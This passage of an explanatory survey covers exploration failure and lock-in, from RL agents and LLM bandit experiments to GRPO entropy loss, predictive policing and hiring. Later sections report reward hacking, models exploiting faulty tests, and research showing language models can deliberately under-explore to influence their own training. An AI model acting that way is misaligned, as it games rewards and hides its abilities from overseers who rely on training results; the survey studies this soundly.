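- When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between the agents shrank substantially. With 50%, it disappeared.
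- When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did better relative to it.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

Overestimation explains only part of the failure. Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the passive agent with the active agent's targets, which stopped it from overestimating values relative to the active agent, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. They conclude that the main cause is the neural network generalizing wrongly to actions that are rare in its data, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem. Such errors can rank a bad action first even if the values are not too high overall, and an agent that acts on this ranking tries the action and learns how bad it is.

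The same weakness affects agents that learn from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's past records. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* attributes it to "extrapolation error", the error in value estimates for actions that the data do not cover. Its remedy, BCQ, trains a second model to propose actions like those in the data, and the agent chooses only among these. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several algorithms on Atari data that a single policy had collected, and a version of BCQ did best. The existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and a DQN agent that collected its own data.

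BCQ prevents an agent from acting on overestimates that it cannot check. But as with pessimism in bandit problems, an action missing from the data stays untried even if it is better. A large and varied dataset reduces the need for this caution. Earlier researchers got strong results using the complete record of a long training run, which held about 200 times as much data as Ostrovski and colleagues' agents kept in memory. In the experiments with paired agents, however, a larger memory mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

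### Predictive models that learn from their own actions

An agent can also act without value estimates, by predicting what a successful player would do next. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that such an agent can misjudge its own actions even if it perfectly predicts the players in its training data.

In one example, an expert trader knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall and always makes a profit. A model trained only on the expert's trades learns to predict a profit from both buying and selling. When it trades by itself, it picks one at random and loses half the time. Training it on its own trades would reveal the mistake.

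Another example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the model has learned from players who pick at random. One in eight of them picks three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. An agent that imitates the winners also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although after a first diamond it would always pick two more and win. Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence", because the agent chooses as if a less competent player were going to make its later moves.

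Retraining the agent on its own games solves the problem. The agent starts with a diamond in a third of its games and wins all of these. It starts with a heart in the rest and wins half of them. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond, so the next version starts with a diamond half the time. The share rises to two thirds in the version after that, then to four fifths, and keeps approaching 100%. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to optimal policies in the limit, and they observed improvements in small experiments with Decision Transformers, which are sequence models that predict actions.

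The correction works here because the agent picks its first card at random, in proportion to the model's predictions. If it always played the more likely card, it would start every game with a heart. Its own data would then contain no games that start with a diamond, and retraining would lock in the mistake.

### Letting current values filter new experience

All these results assume that the reward is correct. If it has a flaw, an agent that learns from its own experience will eventually find the flaw and learn to exploit it, which is known as reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a method that uses the agent's current values to decide which experiences it learns from.

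The agent first trains on data without reward hacking. From these data it learns value estimates and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. It then handles each new experience as follows:

1. If the reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
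3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with its current reward model and value estimates.
4. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In one test environment, an agent has to move a box upwards. A faulty cell gives an extra 5 points each time the agent steps on it, but collecting this bonus repeatedly moves the box down. A copy that learns about the bonus goes after it and neglects the box, so the current reward model gives that copy a low score. In a variant where the bonus did not interfere with moving the box up, the agent accepted all the experiences and learned to collect both rewards, so the filter does not reject every surprising reward.

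Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The robot tasks included a bonus of 50 points for holding an arm still in a hidden region. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws in the reward, while agents with the filter performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the correct reward. In the robot tasks, training with the filter took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as training without it.

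The filter may explain only part of these results. In five of the seven environments, an agent without the filter did equally well by learning from the rewards a frozen reward model predicted instead of the rewards it received. The filter helped most clearly in an environment where a supervisor is sometimes absent. Without the filter, performance there collapsed because the frozen reward model was inaccurate. In another environment, where a bucket makes all tomatoes look watered, the filter worked only because the researchers gave the agent a simulation that showed the tomatoes' true condition.

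The method also guarantees that, if the agent's scores are never off by more than ε from the true value of a policy, the agent will not accept an experience that makes the resulting policy worse by more than 2ε, or reject one that makes it better by more than 2ε. This guarantee is weak if the scores can be far off, and a wrong score can lead the agent to discard the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the reward model predicts 1 point per step for the agent's usual behaviour and 0 for pressing a certain button. The agent presses the button and receives 5. Over 30 simulated steps, the reward model gives 0 points to the copy that learns to press the button and 30 to the other copy, so the agent discards the experience. This is the right decision if the 5 points come from a faulty sensor. If pressing the button is really worth 5 points, the agent gives up 120 points over the 30 steps. The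 reward model never learns from the discarded result, so the agent will probably discard the next one too.

More exploration would not correct this mistake, because the agent has already tried the button. It resembles the agent that avoids a blueberry to protect its love of raspberries, except that it eats the blueberry and refuses to learn from it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting point "can entrench bad preferences". They suspect that the filter rejected some legitimate experiences in one robot task, where average performance was slightly below that of agents trained on the correct reward. The filter can also make the opposite error and accept an exploit that the reward model has already learned to value.

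## Experiments with language models

A language model can play a bandit problem without further training. The prompt describes the arms and lists the rewards so far, and the model replies with the arm it picks next. Its weights don't change between rounds, so it has to infer which arm is best from the prompt.

### Bandit problems in a prompt

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. The best button paid 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.4. Some prompts hinted that the model should balance exploration against immediate reward. Some replaced the raw list of past results with each button's average and number of presses, and some asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

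GPT-4 did best of the three models. The table shows how often it went the last 50 of 100 rounds without pressing the best button. Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs.

| | Runs without the best button in the last 50 rounds | Rounds in which it pressed the button with the best record |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% |
| UCB (optimistic) | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
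| GPT-4, raw list | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, summary | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 0% | 69% |

When GPT-4 saw only a summary, it was almost perfectly greedy. When it saw the raw list, it pressed the button that looked best only about half the time, yet it abandoned the best button as often as the greedy rule did. It tended to repeat one button for long stretches, so a learner can lock in without following the greedy rule.

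Short runs can hide lock-in. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the raw list had a higher median reward than UCB, because the runs that happened to settle on the best button did very well. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs got stuck and the average reward fell well behind UCB's.

Only the combination of summary, hint and reasoning worked. In 40 further runs of 200 rounds, 3% got stuck, compared with 12% when the raw list replaced the summary in the same prompt. With two other prompts, GPT-4 had to give a probability for each button. It never got stuck, but it kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and so made little use of the earlier results.

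In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how many arms Google's Gemma 2 models tried, using versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the other two tried 65%, almost all of them in the first ten rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in the prompt, even if its rewards were low. The largest mostly avoided this but was greedy instead.

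The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. It identified the arm with the highest score in 87% of cases. In those cases, however, it picked the arm that UCB recommended only 21% of the time. It picked the best arm among those it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

The most effective remedy was to make the model try every arm once at the start, which brought the largest model close to UCB. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems raised the smallest model's share of arms tried by about 12 percentage points. Adding a 1-point bonus during training for trying each new arm raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. Training on examples of UCB's choices lowered regret to about UCB's level.

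### Newer models

Some of GPT-4's trouble with raw lists came from arithmetic errors. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) gave models a complete record of five arms and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-5-mini therefore made the greedy choice perfectly on this task, but the task doesn't test whether it would have tried the arms enough to produce a useful record. On a text-based problem where the best action also depended on context, even GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, although the rewards were not linear.

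In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B pass arithmetic questions to one of two simulated assistants, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt gave each assistant's success rate and number of attempts, and warned that an assistant with few attempts might be underexplored. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to choose one assistant in almost every round, and in many runs it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others.

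Fifty rounds are too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably, so any method would sometimes favour the wrong assistant. The extreme choices are more informative, because UCB kept trying both assistants. In a separate test with success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B was mostly choosing the worse assistant at the end of 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and to 0% when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. The small model could use the scores but could not reliably calculate them.

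Persistence matters less when the arms are equal or very different. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always started with the first of two equally good arms and tended to stay with the arm they had chosen, which lost them no reward. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one in 95–98% of rounds under settings that limited randomness. With more randomness, Gemini chose it in 65% of rounds.

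### Searching on a limited budget

Many practical tasks offer far more options than an agent can try. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search problems in which a mediocre solution is easy to find and a better one takes more exploration. The first has a tall, narrow peak hidden among many lower hills. The second is a branching tree where some paths start well and then stop improving, while the best paths start badly. In the third, the agent looks for a combination of true-or-false settings that satisfies as many hidden conditions as possible.

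With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 90% of the score of a simple program on the hills, 62% on the tree and 88% on the hidden conditions. The program for the hills uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far. When the number of queries rose to 48, GPT-5's score on the hills fell from 0.85 to 0.72, while the program's rose from 0.94 to 0.97. These figures come from one instance of each problem, but tests on 50 instances showed the same general pattern.

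Splitting the queries among several independent attempts improved the models' results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting cannot beat the best possible single attempt. If each attempt has a 60% chance of settling early on a poor path, the chance that four independent attempts all do so is 13%. Replacing the full history with periodic summaries also helped.

*OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on longer tasks. It found limited exploration in 38 of them and a failure to use information already gathered in 27, with some failures in both categories. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often limited exploration makes a task fail.

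Exploration can also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory that looks for the best of 160,000 protein variants with 60 noisy measurements. For each measurement, a model can test a new variant or retest an earlier one. Only 7% of variants work, and the simulation rejects requests to test the others. The table compares five models with two simple programs on an artificial problem and on data from a real protein, GB1. The best variant has a value of 8.76 in both.

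| | Repeats, artificial | Value of final choice, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Value of final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Program that tries neighbours of its best variant | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
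| Program that fits a model to its readings | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 came closest to lock-in. On GB1, they used their 60 measurements to test an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants, respectively. Giving them a summary of their readings barely changed how often they repeated tests, but giving them a list of untried variants made them repeat fewer tests and choose much better variants. They had apparently run out of new candidates to propose on their own.

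Gemini 3.1 Pro found good variants but often chose its winner based on a single measurement, which exposed it to the optimizer's curse. Retesting its top candidates in the last round would have recovered only about a quarter of the loss from choosing the wrong variant.

The differences are small on the artificial problem, where the starting variant already had a value of 6.87, and much larger on GB1. The models had no tools and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do. Karim and Keon also tuned the first program's repeat rate to each problem after the runs, an advantage the models did not have.

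Language models can be more useful as a source of options. Harris and Slivkins asked them to suggest a short list of candidates, such as films or titles for a scientific paper, and let a standard bandit algorithm choose among these. The algorithm did far better with these lists than with lists made without a language model.

### Learning from checked answers

Unlike these tests, reinforcement learning on checked answers changes the model's network. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with the known solution or run tests on the code.

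A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to each question with one another. If answer i gets a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

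On difficult questions, most groups contain no correct answer. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, a group of eight has no successes with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and it takes 13 groups on average to get one with a success. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 99% of groups have no successes, and it takes 125 groups on average. The model would then need 693 samples for an even chance of at least one success. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that GRPO makes no progress if the model almost never produces a rewarded answer.

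Plain GRPO keeps no value estimates for individual actions, so it avoids the overestimates that Q-learning produces by computing estimates from other estimates. It also samples answers instead of always giving the most likely one. But if the model almost never uses a good method, GRPO can rarely reinforce it, just as a bandit learner can't learn more about an arm it has stopped pulling.

### Why variety shrinks

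Training can make a method rarer even if it always works. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by method A in 60% of attempts and by method B in 30%. Both methods always give the right answer, and the model makes a mistake in the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so the reward for a right answer is 0.1 above the average and the reward for a wrong one is 0.9 below it.

A basic policy-gradient update changes the score of each option in proportion to its probability times this difference. Method A gains twice as much as method B, because the model uses it twice as often. After one large update, the probabilities might change as follows:

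| | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | +0.6 | 71% |
| Method B | 30% | +0.3 | 26% |
| Mistake | 10% | −0.9 | 3% |

The model makes fewer mistakes, but it also uses method B less often. If B is the only method that works on some harder problem, the model is now less likely to solve it.

Researchers measure this variety by entropy, the average of −log p over the model's choices, where p is the probability of the choice it makes. Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice, and in the example it falls from 0.90 to 0.69. Cui and colleagues studied the effect in 2025 in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In training runs without any measure to preserve entropy, it fell sharply early on, and performance then levelled off. They fitted the relation between performance R and entropy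 H with the formula

R = b − a × e^H

where a and b are constants for a given model and type of data. As H approaches zero, R approaches a ceiling of b − a. On this account, the model gains performance by using up its variety and stops improving when little is left. The formula describes the runs they studied, though, and a training method that preserves variety may not follow it.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

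In 2025, Yue and colleagues began a dispute over whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right.

Suppose that before training, the base model answers one question correctly 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 samples, the base model almost certainly solves the first question and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@256 is 96%. The trained model can reach only 50% because it never solves the second question.

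Tuyls and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments with real models, and cite Yue and colleagues, among others, who also report it. GRPO improves results for small k but can make the model worse than its base model for large k. Tuyls and colleagues see growing evidence that current methods mainly "sharpen" existing behaviour, but note that careful choice of training data and changes to the algorithm can reduce the effect.

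Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability. Random guessing on a question with four options finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time, and a model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. The base model's advantage at large k may therefore partly reflect luck. A user who asks for one answer also benefits from a higher pass@1, even if the base model could have found that answer after more attempts. But a model that no longer produces rare correct answers has less to learn from in the next round of training.

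Reinforcement learning can reduce or increase how much an agent explores. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured the share of important places, objects and states that an agent discovers when it explores an environment without a task. Training Qwen3-4B on tasks with GRPO lowered this share from 28.5% to 18.8%. In the bandit experiments of Schmied and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the model try more arms, although the number fell at first. One likely reason for the difference is that trying more arms directly improves the reward in a bandit problem, whereas an agent trained on familiar tasks can often succeed without exploring.

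### Rewarding unusual answers

Tuyls and colleagues tried to preserve variety by giving the model extra reward for unusual answers. Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, by averaging the model's internal activations over the text. For a group of answers to the same question, it then calculates

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

where λ is a small constant and I the identity matrix. The bonus is larger for an answer that points in a direction few others share.

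For example, if λ = 1 and three answers are represented by (1, 0) and a fourth by (0, 1), each of the three gets a bonus of 1/4 and the fourth gets 1/2. When all four answers are wrong, plain GRPO learns nothing from the group because their rewards are equal. Adding the bonus makes the rewards differ, so the update shifts the model towards the unusual answer.

The researchers first tested the idea without training by using a similar measure to pick a varied set of answers from a large pool. For Qwen2.5-14B, this made finding a correct answer more than 50% more efficient than random picking on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The gains were largest for strong models and difficult questions, while some weak models did worse. The method also failed when the researchers made sampling very random, probably because incoherent text looks unusual too.

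In a test with protein sequences, the method needed 6.7 picks on average to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random picking. The test used other programs to estimate plausibility, so this result still needs laboratory confirmation. Generating the large pool takes extra computation, so the method is useful mainly when checking an answer takes more resources than producing one.

They then added the bonus to GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the new model did as well with 80 samples as the GRPO model did with 256. Across three sets of problems, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples to match GRPO's pass@256. It matched or beat the base model's results at large k, with limited losses at small k. A rival method that gives more reward to correct but improbable answers did slightly better on AIME up to 64 samples and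 worse beyond that.

The base model would have been less likely to produce the new model's answers than those of the model trained with GRPO, which supports the claim that training went beyond sharpening. But 256 samples cannot rule out that the base model would find the new model's answers with more attempts. The bonus also compares answers only within the current batch, so the model can keep earning it for alternatives it has already tried many times.

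### Reward models retrained on the model's own outputs

When no program can check a language model's answers, developers often train a reward model on human ratings and use it to train the language model. They can then collect ratings of the language model's latest responses, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. As in a bandit problem, this corrects the reward model's overestimates more readily than its underestimates.

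Suppose a model can respond to vague requests in three ways, and initially uses each equally often. The reward model overrates long lists and underrates clarifying questions:

| Response | True human rating | Reward model's score at first | Score after people rate the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Direct answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Clarifying question | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Training shifts the model towards long lists. Raters see many of them, and their ratings lower the score for lists from 9 to 5. Direct answers then have the highest score, so the model shifts towards those. If the model has stopped asking clarifying questions, nobody rates them, and their score stays at 3.

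Whether the questions disappear depends partly on a penalty that developers commonly add for moving too far from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy under the reward model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β)

With the corrected scores and β = 1, clarifying questions make up 3.5% of responses. Raters who read 1,000 responses would see about 35 such questions and could correct the score. With β = 0.25, the share drops to 6 in a million, and the raters would probably see none.

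Ratings of other responses may also correct the mistake indirectly, because the reward model scores responses by shared features. If people rate a direct answer highly for being short, the score of a short question may rise too, though another shared feature could just as easily lower it. A more reliable remedy is to have people rate some responses that the current model would rarely produce, drawn from an earlier model, human writers or deliberate exploration.

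### Which motivations training rewards

A 2026 argument in AI safety applies the same reasoning to a model's motivations, meaning internal features that shape its behaviour across many situations. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. Reward depends on what a model does, but the same action can come from different motivations. A programming model may exploit a faulty test because it treats the test as something to cheat, or because it has misread a confusing task while trying to help. Either way, the attempt passes and earns the same reward.

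Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. If so, a model that almost always intends to cheat when it exploits a test will mostly become more inclined to cheat. As with the two equally good methods, a motivation can become dominant simply because it was more common at the start. Exploration therefore determines which motivations can be rewarded, and developers might influence the outcome by changing how the model understands its task during training.

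Some experiments fit this argument. In inoculation prompting, developers change the training prompt to permit or request the unwanted behaviour. The model may still exploit the test during training, but it shows less of the unwanted behaviour in other situations. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful outputs can also make it misbehave more widely, but this effect largely disappears if the prompts present the outputs as educational. Conversely, training only on correct results can increase cheating if the model's written reasoning discusses exploits.

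These experiments do not separate the effect of motivations from the effects of the prompts and actions that accompany them. A model might also learn to describe good intentions while other features control what it does. Long reinforcement learning could produce behaviour that no longer depends on the model's original motivations. Supporters reply that changing a model's motivations does not have to reduce its reward, so training is less likely to undo the change than if developers blocked an action that earns reward.

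A capable model might also influence its own training, much as the agent in the raspberry example avoids an experience that would change its goals. Research in 2026 found that language models can be made to deliberately under-explore during training. So when a model stops improving, developers cannot assume that it has reached the limit of its abilities.

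## Observations of deployed systems

In a proof or a simulated bandit problem, researchers know the true value of every action, so they can tell when a learner has settled on the wrong one. The owner of a deployed system usually doesn't know what the untaken actions would have produced. Some studies are field measurements, which observe a system in use, ideally with a randomized comparison group. Others are replays, which run an algorithm on records of real past decisions. The rest are simulations, which generate outcomes from assumptions, although many start from real data.

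### Patrols that produce their own data

Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will occur and suggest where to send patrols. Officers discover incidents only where they patrol. If the next forecast is based on those incidents, it will tend to send officers back to the same places.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this loop as an urn filled with coloured balls. A city has one officer and two areas, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

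1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides which area the officer visits.
2. The officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, the urn gains a ball of that area's colour.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. A's share of patrols then settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, even though the crime rates are equal.

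If the rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, for which allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give a split of 48% to 52%. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and for such similar rates it can take extremely long. If each area starts with 100 balls and random variation is ignored, officers have to discover about 300,000 incidents before the safer area's share of patrols falls from a half to a third.

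This result differs from lock-in in a bandit problem because the urn does find the best arm, in the sense that an officer who wanted to discover as many incidents as possible should always visit the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues consider it a failure because they want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. A fully greedy rule would be worse by both standards. If the officer always visited the area with more recorded incidents, that area's count could only rise, so the officer would never visit the other area, even if its true rate were higher.

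Residents' crime reports can add data from areas without patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the distortion without removing it. They use estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, with 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. It ends up with all of them if only incidents that police discover are counted, and with about 60%, by their formula, if discovered and reported incidents count equally.

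They correct for this by discarding some of the discovered incidents. The system keeps each incident from one area with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets the other 100. Officers discover about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The system keeps 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves about nine from each. With this rule, the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates.

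The correction works only if both areas get some patrols, because under the fully greedy rule there would be no incidents from the second area to keep. The proof also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if they don't.

### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

*To predict and serve?* (2016), the best-known study of this loop, is a simulation. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, to Oakland's drug crime records from 2010. In PredPol's model, which resembles one for earthquake aftershocks, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. Lum and Isaac compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The algorithm repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, many of them poor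 or with large minority populations. Its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use when the simulation added crimes newly discovered by patrols to the data.

Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police had rejected predictive policing, so the study does not describe a system in use there. Critics questioned whether people commit drug crimes near their homes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. The group adds that the feedback loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

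A more basic objection is that most systems of this kind forecast crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, and do not learn from arrests, as Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) point out in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Mohler had helped to develop the PredPol model. The three researchers analysed a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. The algorithm's map or a police analyst's was chosen at random, and officers were not told which they had received.

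Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This field trial used random assignment, but it was not designed to detect a feedback loop. Both kinds of day occurred in the same divisions, so if patrols had distorted the crime records, the distortion could have affected both maps. The trial also lasted no more than 239 days in any division. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to reported property crimes and say that pessimism may be justified for systems that learn from arrests.

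Reported crimes can be misleading too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which forecasts based on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less crime. This error comes from who calls the police, so it can arise without more patrols.

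Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of PredPol and of hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes. They treated the records as the true crimes and gave each officer a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood. Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings and was usually the fairest by their measures, but they conclude that its bias grew faster and could become worse in the long run. In some settings, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

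The Baltimore simulation suggests that replacing a complex algorithm with a simple one does not stop the feedback loop. But the simulation uses police records as its ground truth, so it cannot show how many crimes were missing from them.

### Outcomes known only for accepted cases

A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if it releases the defendant beforehand. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses this example to explain selective labels, where an earlier decision determines whether an outcome becomes known. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2017 and, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), showed that outcomes from existing human decisions can severely limit what researchers can learn about different decisions. Medicine has long had a similar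 problem, called verification bias, because doctors order a definitive test for only some patients.

A lender does not observe whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so the repayment rate across all applicants can remain uncertain. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those borrowers repay. Without further assumptions, the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 54%, if all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 94%, if all of them would have repaid.

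The bank could narrow this range by assuming that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones with the same income, age and credit record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates by assuming that the records account for any relevant difference between accepted and rejected cases, and that every type of case has some chance of acceptance. If decision makers also use information that isn't in the records, the paper can give only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error.

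The second assumption fails where lock-in would be most complete. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that people whom experts always reject never appear in the labelled data. Suppose a bank lends only to people with a predicted repayment rate of at least 85%, and its model predicts 80% for applicants without a credit history. The bank is making a lasting mistake if their true rate is 92% and is right to reject them if it is 78%, but its records are the same in both cases because it has never lent to anyone in this group. The model may also be accurate for everyone who gets a loan, in which case checking its predictions against repayments would not reveal the mistake.

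### A replay of real hiring decisions

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares a greedy algorithm with an exploring one on the hiring records of a large US company. The records cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

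The researchers used interviews from 2016 and 2017 to train a model that predicts whether an interview would lead to a hire. They then let two algorithms choose whom to interview from the later applicants. The greedy one picked those with the highest predicted chance. The exploring one was a form of UCB, the optimistic method from bandit problems, and ranked applicants by

predicted chance + 1.96 × bonus

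where the bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated both algorithms with the results of interviews that had really taken place.

| | Recruiters | Greedy algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of selected applicants | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of selected applicants | 34% | 41% | 38% |
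| Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants in the later period. The greedy algorithm selected few of them, and the exploring one selected many. Both algorithms had far higher estimated hiring rates than the recruiters, and the greedy algorithm's rate was 5 percentage points higher than the exploring one's. The greedy algorithm's lead fits the theory of short horizons, since 16 months leaves little time for exploration to improve later choices. Varied applicants and a large starting dataset also make greedy choice less risky.

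For the estimates in the last row of the table, Li and colleagues corrected for selective labels by giving more weight to interviews with applicants whom recruiters rarely chose. Suppose an algorithm selects 100 applicants of type X and 100 of type Y. Recruiters interviewed 50 of type X and hired 5, and interviewed 10 of type Y and hired 4. The plain average is 9 hires from 60 interviews, or 15%. Weighting type X interviews by 2 and type Y interviews by 10 gives (5 × 2 + 4 × 10) / 200, or 25%.

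This estimate is too high if recruiters noticed something promising about those ten people that is not in the data. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because recruiters saw little more than the résumé. They also tested it, using the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden quality, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

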